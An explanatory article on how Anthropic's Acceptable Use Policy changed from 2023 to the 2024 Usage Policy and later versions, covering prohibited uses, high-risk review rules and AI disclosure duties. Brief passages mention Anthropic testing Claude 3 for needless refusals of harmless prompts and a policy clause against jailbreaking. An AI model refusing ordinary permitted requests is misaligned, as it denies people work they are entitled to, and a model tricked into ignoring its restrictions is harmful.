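# Anthropic's Acceptable Use Policy: the early versions and the 2024 change to the Usage Policy

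## What did Anthropic's policy forbid in the time of Claude 1 and Claude 2?

Anthropic is an American company that develops Claude, a family of AI models that answer questions, write text and code, and work through documents. Everyone who uses Claude agrees to a policy that lists what they may not do with it. Anthropic called it the Acceptable Use Policy (AUP) in 2023 and has called it the Usage Policy since June 2024. It applies to people who chat with Claude and to businesses that build Claude into their own products or work, usually through the API (the interface software uses to send requests to the model).

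### Acceptable use policies, model cards and rules for the model

An acceptable use policy is a binding document that lists what users may not do with a service. Schools, employers, public libraries and websites had such policies long before AI companies did. In *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, Klyman (2024) examined how AI developers adopted them for foundation models, the large models that developers train on broad data and adapt to many tasks. These policies list the kinds of content that users may not generate and the fields in which they may not use the model. Developers include the list in their terms of service or licence, which gives them the right to punish a breach, for instance by limiting a user's queries or closing the account.

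A model card, by contrast, is a description that a developer publishes alongside a model, and it binds nobody. Anthropic's *Model reporting and information sharing* lists its usual contents as the model's purpose, limitations, training data and performance. Anthropic's card for Claude 3, the 2024 successor to Claude 2, advises against deploying the model in place of a lawyer or a doctor, but refers the reader to the AUP for prohibited uses. As Klyman points out, contracts seldom mention model cards, so calling a use out of scope in a card does not have the force of prohibiting it. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) reports that the model cards for Qwen, a Chinese model family, do not even mention Qwen's usage policy.

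Developers also write rules for the model. Anthropic's are in its constitution, a set of written principles for its AI systems. *Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (2024), a proposal for standard disclosures by developers, separates the two kinds of rules in its example entries for Claude 2. The AUP covers prohibited uses, and the constitution covers what the model may and may not do. Rules for the model usually restrict more than rules for users. Klyman notes that many developers train their models to be polite but don't forbid users to generate something rude. A refusal from Claude therefore doesn't prove that the user broke the policy. The two sets of rules are still connected in training and testing. When Anthropic tested Claude 3 for needless refusals, it looked for harmless prompts that the model had mistaken for breaches of the AUP.

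### How the policy became binding, and since when

Anthropic's *Terms of Service* (2023), effective September 6 of that year, made compliance with the AUP part of the contract with users. It allowed people to use the services "only in compliance with" the Terms, the AUP and the law, which it called the "Permitted Use". Users could use Claude's outputs only for the Permitted Use, and by submitting a prompt they vouched that it did not violate the AUP. An employee who accepted the Terms for a company bound the company to them. A breach of the policy was therefore a breach of the Terms, which ended automatically, without notice, when a user breached them. Automatic termination was harsher than the warnings, adjusted safety settings and suspensions that the policy mentions.

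Anthropic later split this contract in two. Its *Commercial Terms of Service* (2024) applied to organisations from January 2024. Its *Consumer Terms of Service* (2024) applied to individuals from February 2024 and stated explicitly that the AUP was part of their contract.

The record of the policy before September 2023 is incomplete. Anthropic released the first Claude on March 14, 2023. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude* (2023) describes a closed trial with partners such as Notion, Quora and DuckDuckGo, after which other businesses could request access. Anthropic could still choose its customers at that stage, and wrote that it had selected its partners carefully. Claude 2 followed on July 11, along with a public test version of the website claude.ai, open to anyone in the United States and the United Kingdom. By then, thousands of businesses were using the API, according to Anthropic's *Claude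 2* (2023). Anthropic had more need of a written list of prohibitions now that it had many users it had not selected.

The oldest version that the public can now read is Anthropic's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023), which took effect on September 15, 2023, two months after the release of Claude 2. It was not the first version. Anthropic numbered it 1.4 in a copy that Thomson Reuters hosts as an exhibit, and the Terms of September 6 already referred to an acceptable use policy. No readable copy of an earlier version has surfaced. Anthropic's archived page for the September text has no link to a predecessor, whereas the page for Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024) does. It is therefore unknown what the policy forbade when Claude first came out in March 2023, or how much Anthropic changed it when opening claude.ai to the public.

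In the summer of 2023, Anthropic advised people in its Claude 2 announcement not to use AI assistants where physical or mental health is involved. The policy of that September contained no such ban. It let businesses use Claude in giving legal, medical or financial advice if a qualified professional reviewed the content first.

### Seven groups of prohibitions for everyone

The 2023 policy prohibits using Anthropic's products "in connection with, including to generate" the content it lists. The ban therefore covers what people do with Claude as well as the text they get from it.

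The group on abusive or fraudulent content was the longest, with eight clauses. Most of them covered online abuse such as spam, phishing, malware and breaking into computer systems. The last protected Anthropic's own business by forbidding users to train an AI model on Claude's prompts and results, which the policy called model scraping. The Terms of Service went further and forbade building any product that competed with Anthropic's.

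The policy next forbids child sexual exploitation or abuse, including grooming and content that merely describes abuse. This is the only category for which Anthropic commits to reporting content to the authorities where appropriate.

The category of deceptive or misleading content covers disinformation campaigns and fake reviews, but also plagiarism, pyramid schemes and tracking a person's location without consent. Its first clause forbids users to impersonate a human "by presenting results as human-generated". This was probably aimed at bots that pose as people, which the second half of the clause describes. Read literally, it could also cover an office worker who sends out a memo drafted by Claude under their own name, although Anthropic had just advertised Claude as able to write memos and letters.

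The group on illegal or highly regulated goods and services covers weapons, illegal substances, human trafficking and instructions for any type of crime. One clause forbids engaging "in any illegal activity", which makes several of the others redundant. Users also may not "gamble or bet on sports", although this is legal in many places.

Under psychologically or emotionally harmful content, the policy forbids shaming, bullying or harassing people, and encouraging self-harm. Under sexually explicit content, it forbids pornography and "erotic chats", with no exception for fiction.

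The last category on the list was violent, hateful or threatening content, including threats, the promotion of terrorism and hate speech. One clause also forbade users to "describe" violent acts against persons, animals or property, and made no exception for crime novels, history lessons or news summaries. Anthropic was promoting Claude for creative writing and summarization at the time, so it can hardly have meant to ban these. Because the wording was so broad, the limits in practice depended on which breaches Anthropic chose to pursue.

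### Seven prohibitions for businesses only

A separate list of "Prohibited Business Use Cases" applied to businesses in addition to everything above.

| Prohibited business use | What the clause covered |
|---|---|
| Political campaigning or lobbying | Targeted campaigns to influence elections or referendums; political advocacy and lobbying |
| Covert tracking, targeting or surveillance | Gathering information on people in order to track, target or report on their identity, including facial recognition, battlefield management and predictive policing |
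| Social scoring | Rating individuals by their trustworthiness or social behaviour |
| Criminal justice decisions | Eligibility for parole; sentencing |
| Automated financing decisions | Eligibility for financial products; creditworthiness |
| Automated employment and housing decisions | Employability and other employment decisions; eligibility for housing, including leases and home loans |
| Law enforcement | Any application, apart from listed uses by US agencies |

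Because the ban on political campaigning applied only to businesses, a volunteer who asked Claude for help with a leaflet supporting a local candidate broke no rule on this list, while a consultancy that produced the same leaflet for a paying campaign did. Anthropic's *Identifiers of AI-generated material* also describes political campaigning as a prohibited business use, and disinformation as forbidden in general. The rules for businesses and individuals differed less on surveillance, because the ban on tracking people without their consent applied to everyone.

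The policy does not define "business". The word must have had a broad meaning, since private companies do not decide on parole and the clause on law enforcement mentions police organisations.

Two of the bans covered only "automated" decisions. A lender broke the policy if its software approved or refused loans based on Claude's output alone. As worded, the ban did not apply if a loan officer read Claude's summary of an application and then decided. The policy does not define how much a person had to contribute before a decision stopped being automated. The clause on criminal justice does not include the word "automated", so it seems to have barred judges from using Claude for sentencing decisions at all.

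Law enforcement was the only item with exceptions, and these were for US organisations. They could use Claude for back-office work such as call centre support, document summaries and accounting. They could also analyse data to locate missing persons "and other applications", provided the work did not impair anyone's liberty, civil liberties or human rights. Those three words made the second exception much wider than missing persons, and agencies had to work out for themselves what else qualified or ask Anthropic by email.

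### How the list compared with other developers' lists

This was a long list by industry standards. Klyman compared the policies of 30 developers in a table last updated on April 18, 2024, shortly before Anthropic changed its policy's name. Klyman read every line of every policy and listed each distinct use that it prohibited, merging variants, so that generating, promoting and distributing spam all became "spam". This gave 127 categories. Klyman then checked every policy against the full list, scoring it 1 for a category if it named that use in nearly identical language and 0 if it did not.

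Anthropic scored 69, or 54 percent of the categories. OpenAI and the Canadian developer Cohere came next with 46 each. Among developers that, like Anthropic, do not release their models for download, the average was 20, and the search company Perplexity had 12. The 2023 policy has only 27 bulleted clauses for everyone, a paragraph on child abuse and the seven business bans. The score is higher than the number of clauses because a single clause can name several uses. For example, Anthropic's text lists fraud, scams and malware on one line, but Klyman counts them as separate categories.

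Twenty-six of the 30 policies named misinformation or disinformation, but only nine named political content and seven, including Anthropic's, named weapons. The nine that named political content all came from startups, including Anthropic and OpenAI. Amazon, Google and Meta had no such rule.

Klyman also calculated how far each pair of developers agreed. The measure is the share of categories in which both have the same score:

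agreement = (categories that both prohibit + categories that neither prohibits) / 127

Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, was distributing models from Anthropic and six other developers: AI21 Labs, Cohere, Meta, Mistral, Stability AI and Amazon itself. Anthropic's policy had an agreement score below 0.6 with each of the other six policies, which means it differed from each in at least 51 categories. Klyman concludes that Amazon would have to enforce several substantially different policies at once.

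The length of Anthropic's list explains only part of this. If Anthropic had prohibited everything that Cohere did and 23 more categories, the two would have agreed on 104 categories, a score of 0.82. A score below 0.6 means that at least 14 of Cohere's 46 prohibitions are missing from Anthropic's 69. One of them is the prohibition on content that promotes eating disorders, which Klyman found in the policies of Cohere, Meta, Mistral and the chatbot company Character.AI, but not in Anthropic's.

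That example also shows why a count does not measure strictness. Anthropic's ban on encouraging "any form of self-harm" could easily cover the promotion of eating disorders, but it isn't counted in that category because the wording differs. All 30 policies prohibit content that breaks the law, and Klyman notes that such catch-all rules cover risks that nobody has listed. A developer with a dozen broad prohibitions can forbid more than a developer with 60 narrow ones. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (2026), a later comparison of five companies, found the reverse problem in Google's policy, which appears to cover many areas but has only a few specific clauses in each.

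A score of 1 also doesn't show how firm a prohibition is. Klyman lists Anthropic among the developers that restrict legal and financial advice, next to Meta, whose Llama 2 licence prohibited unqualified professional advice. Anthropic's policy allowed legal and financial advice once a professional had reviewed it. A table of ones and zeros can't record that difference, which mattered to any law firm or bank that wanted to build on Claude.

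## What changed in 2024 besides the name?

Anthropic revised the policy in May 2024, according to its *U.S. elections readiness* (2024), and the new version took effect on June 6. Anthropic also made Claude available in Europe that May. *Updates to our Acceptable Use Policy (now “Usage Policy”)*, an undated Anthropic support article, summarises the new rules and announces an iPhone app, a subscription plan for teams and the opening of claude.ai to people in the EU. *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (Rijo, 2026) lists five versions of the policy up to November 2026, including one that took effect on June 26, 2024, twenty days after the renamed version.

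Anthropic listed three changes in the support article. It restructured the policy and gave more detail about the people and organisations covered. It identified certain "high-risk use cases" and added requirements for them. It also required organisations building on Claude to tell users they were dealing with an AI system, though this was only partly new because the 2023 policy already required businesses to disclose that their chatbots were not human. Anthropic did not list two changes that mattered more to many users. It extended several business-only bans to everyone and removed credit, hiring and housing decisions from the list of prohibited uses.

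The new name by itself changed nobody's obligations, and Anthropic gave no reason for it in that article or in its posts about elections that mention the update. The 2023 policy already set conditions for permitted uses as well as listing forbidden ones, so "Usage Policy" would arguably have suited it too. Both the 2024 policy and the current one open with a note that the document is "also referred to as" the AUP. Anthropic's consumer terms of October 2025 still use "Acceptable Use Policy", but Anthropic treats that as the document's former name in its terms for schools.

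### Three parts and twelve headings

In 2024 Anthropic merged the separate lists of prohibitions for everyone and for businesses, and divided the policy into three parts:

- The Universal Usage Standards are prohibitions that bind all users, whether individuals, developers or businesses.
- The High-Risk Use Case Requirements allow uses in seven fields, such as law, healthcare and finance, on condition that the user adds safeguards.
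- The Disclosure Requirements apply to customer-facing chatbots and agents, and to products that let minors interact with Claude.

After the merger, it also mattered less who counted as a business, since a freelancer or a charity no longer had to work out which list of prohibitions applied.

The Universal Usage Standards have twelve headings, each phrased as an instruction beginning with "Do Not". They cover, in order:

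1. children's safety
2. critical infrastructure
3. violence and hateful behaviour
4. privacy and identity
5. illegal or highly regulated weapons and goods
6. psychologically or emotionally harmful content
7. misinformation
8. political campaigns and interference in elections
9. criminal justice, law enforcement, censorship and surveillance
10. fraudulent, abusive or predatory practices
11. abuse of Anthropic's platform
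12. sexually explicit content

These headings contain 68 clauses, not counting the two exceptions for law enforcement. The 2023 policy had 35 prohibitions, counting its paragraph on child abuse as one and including the seven business bans. Much of the growth comes from added detail. The paragraph on child abuse became six clauses, which name sextortion, the impersonation of minors and role-play with the model. The section on fraud gained clauses on payday loans, abusive debt collection and counterfeit goods, though the old bans on scams and illegal activity may already have covered some of these.

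### What Anthropic added, widened, dropped and moved

The table compares the main prohibitions in the two texts.

| Change | Subject | 2023 policy | 2024 policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added | Critical infrastructure | Only general bans on breaking into or disrupting computer systems | No disrupting power grids, water plants, telecoms or air traffic control; no breaking into voting machines or healthcare databases |
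| Added | Disordered eating | Only a general ban on encouraging self-harm | Named as a form of self-harm, along with compulsive exercise |
| Added | Medical and scientific misinformation | Only a general ban on disinformation campaigns | No false or misleading information on medical, health or science issues |
| Added | Emotion recognition | No rule | No building or supporting systems that infer people's emotions |
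| Added | Biometric categorisation | No rule, apart from the ban on facial recognition | No sorting people by biometric data to infer race, beliefs, sexual orientation and similar traits |
| Added | Censorship | No rule | No finding content to censor for a government organisation |
| Added | Jailbreaking | Only a general ban on interfering with Anthropic's products | No bypassing of restrictions to get harmful outputs, unless Anthropic has approved the use |
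| Widened | Political campaigning and lobbying | Businesses only | Everyone |
| Widened | Social scoring | Businesses only | Everyone |
| Widened | Parole and sentencing decisions; law enforcement | Businesses only | Everyone |
| Dropped | Sports betting | Forbidden | No rule |
| Dropped | Describing violent acts | Forbidden | No general ban; graphic violence and gore still forbidden |
| Moved | Automated decisions on credit, jobs and housing | Forbidden to businesses | Allowed as high-risk uses, with safeguards |

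The policy still did not include disordered eating when Klyman last updated the comparison of developers in April 2024. Anthropic added it within weeks, though it is unknown whether Klyman's work prompted the addition. A separate new clause, on unhealthy body image and beauty standards, forbade using Claude "to critique anyone's body shape or size".

The clause on jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions) affected safety researchers as well as abusers. These researchers often have to provoke harmful outputs to measure how easily a model produces them. Under the 2024 wording, they needed an "authorized use-case approved by Anthropic" to do so.

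With the two omissions, Anthropic dropped rules that were too broad to take literally. The ban on describing violence covered crime novels and news summaries. The rules that replaced it are closer to what Anthropic presumably wanted to stop, although one still forbids gory content "inspired by real acts of violence", which could include a frank account of a massacre in a history book.

Moving credit, hiring and housing decisions to the high-risk list gave lenders and employers less freedom than the table suggests. The 2023 ban covered only automated decisions, so it did not apply to a bank whose loan officer made the final decision. The rules became stricter for that bank in June 2024, when a qualified professional had to review such decisions before they became final and the bank had to tell the customer about the use of AI. A loan decision made by software alone still broke the policy,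 because no professional had reviewed it.

### Did the additions come from the EU AI Act?

Article 5 of the EU AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence, lists the practices it bans outright. The European Parliament approved the Act in March 2024, and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, approved it on May 21. The same month, Anthropic revised its policy and opened claude.ai to Europeans.

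The wording is better evidence than the dates that Anthropic drew on the Act, because the similarities are very unlikely to be a coincidence. Article 5 prohibits biometric categorisation used to infer race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation, and Anthropic's clause lists the same characteristics in the same order. The Act forbids exploiting people because of their "age, disability or a specific social or economic situation", and Anthropic used that exact phrase. Both texts also prohibit "subliminal", "manipulative" and "deceptive" techniques that distort people's behaviour by impairing their decisions.

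Still, the link is an inference, since Anthropic has not said that it drew on the Act. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) comes closest, listing "regulatory developments" among the reasons for the next major revision.

If Anthropic borrowed the wording, it left out some of the limits. The Act prohibits inferring people's emotions only in workplaces and education, and makes exceptions for medical and safety reasons. The 2024 policy banned emotion recognition everywhere, without exceptions. Read literally, the ban covered software that flags angry emails to a customer service desk. The current policy has an exception "for medical or safety reasons" but still doesn't limit the ban to work and education.

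The EU AI Act can't explain the whole revision. Article 5 contains nothing about sabotaging infrastructure, disordered eating, medical misinformation, censorship or jailbreaking. The 2023 policy already had a clause on social scoring. That clause may also have had a European source, because it refers to "trustworthiness or social behavior", and the Act's first draft, from 2021, defined social scoring in much the same terms. In the current policy, Anthropic forbids social scoring only when it is done without notifying people or without their consent.

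### Political campaigning: a wider ban, then a much narrower one

Anthropic described its political rule as universal before the policy's text made it so. The 2023 policy listed the ban on campaigning and lobbying among its rules for businesses. But in February 2024, *Preparing for global elections in 2024* (2024) stated that Anthropic didn't allow "anyone" to use Claude for targeted political campaigns. Candidates, for example, could not use it to build chatbots that pretended to be them. Anthropic explained this as caution about a new technology. When it updated the post on May 28, it described the policy revision as clarifying the definitions of lobbying and campaigning. The company may have seen it that way, but the revision extended the ban to individual users for the first time.

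The 2024 ban on political campaigning and lobbying was very broad. It forbade promoting any "political candidate, party, issue or position", and asking for votes, donations or public support. Anthropic defined lobbying to include direct communication with officials and efforts to sway public opinion on specific legislation. In 2023, a volunteer could ask Claude for help with a leaflet for a local candidate, and a tenant could ask for help with a letter urging a legislator to support a rent bill, without breaking a campaigning rule. The 2024 policy prohibited both. Three further clauses targeted deception and sabotage: smear campaigns based on false information, the disruption of elections and false information about voting. The campaigning and lobbying clauses applied even to truthful material signed by its author.

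When Anthropic announced the next revision in August 2025, it acknowledged users' complaints that the blanket approach got in the way of policy research, civic education and political writing. From September 15, 2025, the policy allowed the leaflet and the letter again, but prohibited political uses that were deceptive, disrupted democratic processes or involved targeting voters. It prohibited lobbying only if it relied on false or fabricated claims.

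The current policy, in force since November 12, 2026, goes further still. As Rijo points out, Anthropic has removed the ban on "personalized vote or campaign targeting based on individual profiles or data". The remaining section on elections has five clauses:

- automated calls or messages, sent at scale, that hide their artificial origin
- content that falsely appears to come from a real candidate, official, campaign or news outlet
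- false or misleading information about politics and elections
- disruption of voting, counting or certification
- the use of deception or intimidation to keep people from voting

A new section on deceptive campaigns covers both politics and commerce. It forbids hiding who is behind a message, or using fake accounts and websites to make a view look more popular than it is. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) reports that state media, government propaganda offices and commercial firms had used Claude to run fake accounts and fabricated news sites. The old policy already prohibited this, but in clauses spread across several sections.

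The end of the targeting ban was more than a clarification, which is how Anthropic described most of the 2026 changes. A campaign may now ask Claude to write a different message for each voter, provided that the messages are truthful and don't conceal their source. It is less clear whether the campaign may use Claude to build the voter profiles behind those messages, because Anthropic still forbids tracking people's online activities or associations without their consent, including by analyzing data that was already collected.

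Anthropic's attitude to election questions changed over the same period. In February 2024, it steered users away from Claude when they asked about voting, because the model could invent facts and its knowledge was out of date. By April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) argued that models able to answer such questions accurately and impartially could be "a positive force for the democratic process". Anthropic did not present this as the reason for relaxing the campaign rules, but both changes show that it had become less wary of political uses in themselves.

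### Law enforcement: from a list of exceptions to a test of rights

Like the 2023 version, the 2024 policy prohibited all law enforcement applications, with some exceptions. Anthropic extended these exceptions from US organisations to law enforcement organisations in general, and added internal training to the permitted office work. But it narrowed the exception for missing persons by changing "other applications" to "other related applications".

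The current policy no longer lists exceptions. Instead, it prohibits police uses of Claude that infringe anyone's liberty, civil liberties or human rights. This general test has almost the same wording as a condition that limited the missing-persons exception in 2023 and 2024.

The September 2025 revision almost certainly made this change. Anthropic wrote when it announced the revision that August that the earlier wording had various exceptions, which sometimes made it hard to tell what the policy permitted, and that it had replaced that wording with something more straightforward. The June 26, 2024, version must therefore still have had the exceptions.

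Anthropic added that the update "does not change what is allowed or prohibited", but that is hard to reconcile with the texts. The 2024 rule prohibited police uses that were not among its exceptions, while the later rule allows them unless they impair someone's rights or break another clause. Suppose a police force wants Claude to analyse accident records and identify the most dangerous road junctions. On a plain reading, the 2024 rule prohibited this, because it is hardly the kind of back-office work the policy listed and has nothing to do with missing persons. The current rule permits it, because the analysis threatens nobody's liberty and the policy expressly allows work with aggregated data.

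Anthropic's statement could still be true of its practice. In the announcement, it described the old exceptions as covering "back-office tools and analytical applications", which is much broader than searching for missing persons. If its staff had already been approving all kinds of analytical work, the new wording only made the policy match their decisions. Police forces that relied on the published text would not have known about those approvals.

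In 2024, Anthropic forbade using Claude to "make determinations" in criminal justice, such as parole and sentencing decisions. The current policy goes further and forbids using Claude to make or suggest decisions to investigate, charge, arrest, detain, prosecute, sentence or release someone. Human review does not lift the ban, because Anthropic excludes these decisions from the high-risk uses that a qualified person can approve. A detective may therefore ask Claude to research the law on searches, but not to suggest which of two suspects to investigate.

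## What must a business do before using Claude for legal, medical or financial work?

In 2023, Anthropic set two conditions for businesses that used Claude "as part of providing legal, medical, or financial advice to consumers". A qualified professional in the field had to review any content before it reached consumers, a rule Anthropic called human-in-the-loop. The business was responsible for the accuracy of that content. It also had to tell its customers that Anthropic's services helped inform its decisions or recommendations.

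### 2023: a professional reviews everything

The word "any" made this rule strict. If a law firm used Claude to advise consumers, a lawyer had to check even a general explanation of how small claims courts work. A chatbot that gave legal advice in real time was practically impossible, because a lawyer would have had to approve each reply before the customer saw it.

The rule was otherwise narrow. It protected only consumers, so a firm could use Claude to advise a corporate client without meeting either condition. It covered advice in three fields and left out insurance claims and university admissions. Decisions on credit, jobs and housing came under the separate ban on automated decisions. The rule did not apply to private individuals, so a tenant could ask Claude about an eviction notice without involving a lawyer.

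Anthropic's advice outside the contract was more cautious. Besides the health warning in the Claude 2 announcement, Anthropic gave a broader one in the Claude 3 model card, *The Claude 3 Model Family* (2024). The card advised against using the models "on their own in high-stakes situations" where a wrong answer could cause harm, and called for a human to review any response. This advice covered every high-stakes field, including those the policy left out, but did not ask for the reviewer to be qualified.

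Test results from the time show why Anthropic was cautious. Claude 2 correctly answered 76.5 percent of the multiple-choice questions on the American bar exam, according to Anthropic. The best Claude 3 model reached 85 percent, but still got about one in seven wrong. It also got about a quarter of the questions in a biomedical set wrong.

The Claude 3 card also described the policy inaccurately. It listed decisions on financing, employment and housing as prohibited, although the policy banned only automated ones. It also mentioned a duty that isn't in the 2023 policy, to outline the AI system's capabilities and limitations. A business that relied on the card would have thought the rules were stricter than they were.

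Anthropic's undated support page for developers, *I’m planning to launch a product using the Claude API*, lists professional review and AI disclosure among its "additional safety recommendations". A business that read only this page could have wrongly concluded that both were optional.

### 2024: more fields, but fewer outputs in each

In June 2024, Anthropic replaced the three fields with seven "high-risk" areas.

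| High-risk area | What it covered |
|---|---|
| Legal | Legal interpretation and guidance; decisions with legal implications |
| Healthcare | Diagnosis, patient care, medical guidance and other healthcare decisions |
| Insurance | Underwriting (deciding whom to insure and at what price), claims and coverage |
| Finance | Investment advice, loan approvals, creditworthiness |
| Employment and housing | Résumé screening, hiring and other employment decisions; eligibility for leases and home loans |
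| Academic testing, accreditation and admissions | Companies that run admissions, language or professional exams; agencies that certify educational institutions |
| Media and journalism | Content that Claude generates automatically for publication |

A business whose product fell into one of these areas then had to work out which outputs needed review by a qualified professional. Review was mandatory when Claude provided advice, a recommendation or a "subjective decision" that directly affected individuals, and either the advice went to consumers or the general public or the decision was about an individual. Anthropic "strongly encouraged" review of all other outputs but did not require it.

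If Claude recommended that an insurer reject a customer's claim, a qualified professional had to review the decision before it became final. Review was optional if Claude wrote a letter confirming that the claim had arrived, or summarised market trends for the insurer's managers.

The change therefore left a law firm with fewer texts to check than in 2023, because it could now publish a general explanation of small claims courts without a lawyer's approval. The insurer had more to check, because the 2023 conditions had not mentioned insurance.

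Journalism did not fit this scheme well. A match report written by Claude fell into a high-risk area, but it is neither advice nor a decision about anyone, so the policy, read literally, only encouraged review by an editor. Rijo says the September 2025 version required human review of automated publishing, but the review clause in that version, too, referred to advice, recommendations and decisions. Anthropic may have intended a stricter rule for publishers than it wrote.

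Anthropic excluded wellness advice from the healthcare area, giving sleep, stress, nutrition and exercise as examples. The 2023 policy had no such exclusion. The new exclusion helped the makers of fitness and meditation apps, but its boundary was vague. A meal plan is nutrition advice, but one for someone with diabetes could equally count as medical guidance, and the policy gave no test for telling them apart.

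### Three separate duties to disclose AI

Anthropic has three disclosure rules that are easy to confuse because they all concern honesty about AI. They apply to different people, and a product may have to comply with all three.

The 2023 and 2024 policies both prohibited everyone, including individuals, from passing off Claude's work as human. The current policy drops the general ban on "presenting results as human-generated" but forbids using fake personas or impersonation to mislead people about where content came from or to convince them they are dealing with a human. It also forbids submitting AI-assisted work "without proper permission or attribution", so an office worker who signs a memo drafted by Claude may still need the employer's permission.

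**Businesses had to tell people when AI informed advice or a decision.** This duty applied in the high-risk areas, which numbered three in 2023 and seven in 2024. It applied even when a professional had reviewed the output, so a lawyer who corrected and signed a letter drafted by Claude still had to tell the client about the AI. In 2024, a business had to tell its "customers or end users". A loan applicant is a bank's customer, but it was doubtful whether employers had to tell job applicants anything, because an applicant is not the employer's customer and the recruiter is the one who uses the software.

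**A business must tell chatbot users that they are talking to an AI.** This rule applies to all subjects, not only law, medicine and finance. In 2023, it covered any "automated service" in which outside users dealt directly with Claude.

In 2024, Anthropic gave this duty a separate part of the policy, explicitly mentioned AI agents, and added a rule for products that let minors interact with Claude. The mention of agents probably changed little, since an agent that deals with customers is also an automated service. The rule for minors went further, requiring organisations that offered such products to disclose the AI and follow additional guidelines in Anthropic's help centre.

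The 2023 and 2024 policies didn't specify when or how a chatbot had to identify itself. The current policy requires it to do so at the start of each chat session or in the product's interface, so a permanent label on the screen is enough. The earlier wording on advice, "you are using our services", could have meant that a business had to name Anthropic as its supplier. Now the business only has to disclose that it used AI.

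### 2025: an exemption for dealings between businesses

When Anthropic announced the next major revision in August 2025, it said it was clarifying that the high-risk requirements applied only when Claude's outputs were "consumer-facing", and not to interactions between businesses. That description was largely accurate for the review of advice, because the 2024 policy already required review only when the advice was for consumers or the public. But the 2024 duty to disclose had no such limit, so a law firm that used Claude in advising a corporate client had to tell the client under the 2024 wording, but not under the 2025 announcement.

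The announcement was harder to apply to outputs that only a business sees but that concern an individual. One example is a tool for ranking job applicants that a software company sells to employers. The ranking seems exempt because it passes from one business to another, but the September 2025 review clause covered decisions "directly affecting individuals or consumers", which fits job applicants well. The clause is quoted in *High-Risk Use Case Operator Safeguard Requirements*, a page from ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms. The disclosure clause applied only if the business presented outputs directly to individuals, so the employer did not have to tell applicants who never saw the ranking.

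### 2026: eleven areas and a definition of "qualified"

Anthropic published the current policy on October 8, 2026, five weeks before it took effect. The high-risk requirements no longer include the phrase "consumer-facing" and now apply to "anyone who uses our products to make a High-risk AI Recommendation" or to control certain equipment.

This only partly undoes the 2025 limit. A law firm advising a company is still exempt, because the legal area covers advice to individuals. Anthropic also excludes business operations that do not "advise or decide about a specific individual". But the tool for ranking job applicants now clearly falls under the requirements, even if only employers see the ranking.

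Anthropic says the duties stay the same and the policy now specifies more exactly when they apply, according to *Claudes neue Usage Policy* (Cornelißen, 2026), an article for German product teams. That is a fair description for a bank that was already dealing with consumers, but for an employer that relied on the 2025 announcement, the duty to tell job applicants about the AI is new in practice.

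Read literally, "anyone" could also include a tenant who asks Claude about their own eviction, so the tenant would need a lawyer to review the answer. Anthropic is very unlikely to have meant this, since the stated purpose of the requirements is to protect the people affected by advice and decisions.

The eleven areas are legal advice, medicine, finance, credit, insurance, housing, employment, education and credentials, access to healthcare, public benefits and services, and legal status and adjudication. Most come from splitting the 2024 areas. Eligibility for public benefits is a newly named area. Education now clearly includes universities that rank their own applicants, whereas the 2024 wording referred to testing companies and accreditation agencies. Automated journalism is no longer on the list, as Rijo points out, so a news site needs no review or disclosure under these requirements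 to publish articles written by Claude.

The entries are also more precise. In 2024, the legal area included any "decisions with legal implications", which could cover almost every contract a company signs. The legal area now covers advice to individuals about their rights, obligations or liability, or about what to do in a specific matter, as well as documents prepared for them to sign or file.

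#### Who may review, and what counts as a review

Neither the 2023 nor the 2024 policy explained what made a professional "qualified". Under the current policy, the reviewer needs the training or experience to evaluate the output in the relevant field, and a licence if the law requires one for the activity. An experienced recruiter can therefore review a hiring recommendation, but a hospital's office manager can't review a diagnosis.

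The reviewer must "meaningfully" review the recommendation and have the authority to change it, so an employee who may only click "approve" does not qualify. Anthropic also makes the reviewer responsible for the result, whereas the earlier versions made the business responsible. It probably still expects the business to answer for breaches, because the business is the one that could lose its contract.

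#### Exemptions for general information and good news

Anthropic has replaced the 2024 policy's optional review with a list of uses that are exempt from the high-risk requirements. The list covers general information, wellness content, internal drafts, and explanations of advice that a qualified person has already given. It also covers cases where Claude carries out a decision that a person has made, or applies a fixed formula without making any judgment about the individual.

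Certain decisions "wholly favorable to the individual" no longer need human review where the law permits. An insurer may let Claude pay a claim or approve treatment that a clinician has ordered, and a public agency may let it grant or continue a benefit. Partial approvals, reduced amounts and approvals with conditions do not qualify. If Claude recommends paying only $800 of a $1,000 claim, a qualified person must review the recommendation first.

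These exemptions don't cover loans, jobs or housing. Anthropic doesn't explain why, but a loan may do harm if the borrower can't afford to repay it, even though they wanted it, and hiring one applicant usually means turning down another.

#### Machines that can hurt people

The policy now also covers physical equipment that acts on Claude's outputs without human approval and could injure someone. It lists six kinds of action, including driving vehicles, operating heavy machinery and controlling hazardous chemicals. The one most relevant to medical work is acting on the human body, such as by adjusting a drug dose.

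If a hospital connected Claude to an infusion pump in this way, a qualified person would have to be able to watch the pump and stop it at any time. The pump would have to stop or hold a safe state if it lost its connection to Anthropic. The pump itself, or a controller independent of Claude, would have to enforce the maximum dose, because a model that recommends a dangerous dose might also fail to notice that it is dangerous.

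### Four products under three versions of the policy

The table shows how much review four products needed under each text.

| Product | 2023 policy | 2024 policy | Current policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot answering tenants' legal questions | A lawyer reviews every answer first | A lawyer reviews advice; review of general information is optional | A qualified person reviews advice on the tenant's own case; general information is exempt |
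| Automated loan approval | Forbidden | Allowed if a qualified professional reviews each decision before it is final | Allowed on the same condition; no review if Claude only applies a fixed formula |
| Résumé screening | Forbidden if the software decides alone; no review rule if a person decides | A qualified professional reviews each decision before it is final | A qualified person reviews Claude's screening, ranking or rejection before the employer acts on it |
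| Sleep-advice app | Unclear; a professional reviews everything if the advice counts as medical | No review | No review of general content; review of diagnosis and treatment |

Whether the tenants' chatbot needs human review now depends on how it answers. No one has to review a general explanation of when landlords may keep a deposit. But if a tenant describes a stained carpet and asks whether the landlord may keep their deposit, the answer is advice, and a qualified person must check it before the tenant sees it. The operator can hold such answers for review or limit the chatbot to general information. Where the law lets people without a licence advise tenants, the reviewer could be an experienced housing adviser instead of a lawyer. Under all three texts, the chatbot must tell tenants that it is an AI.

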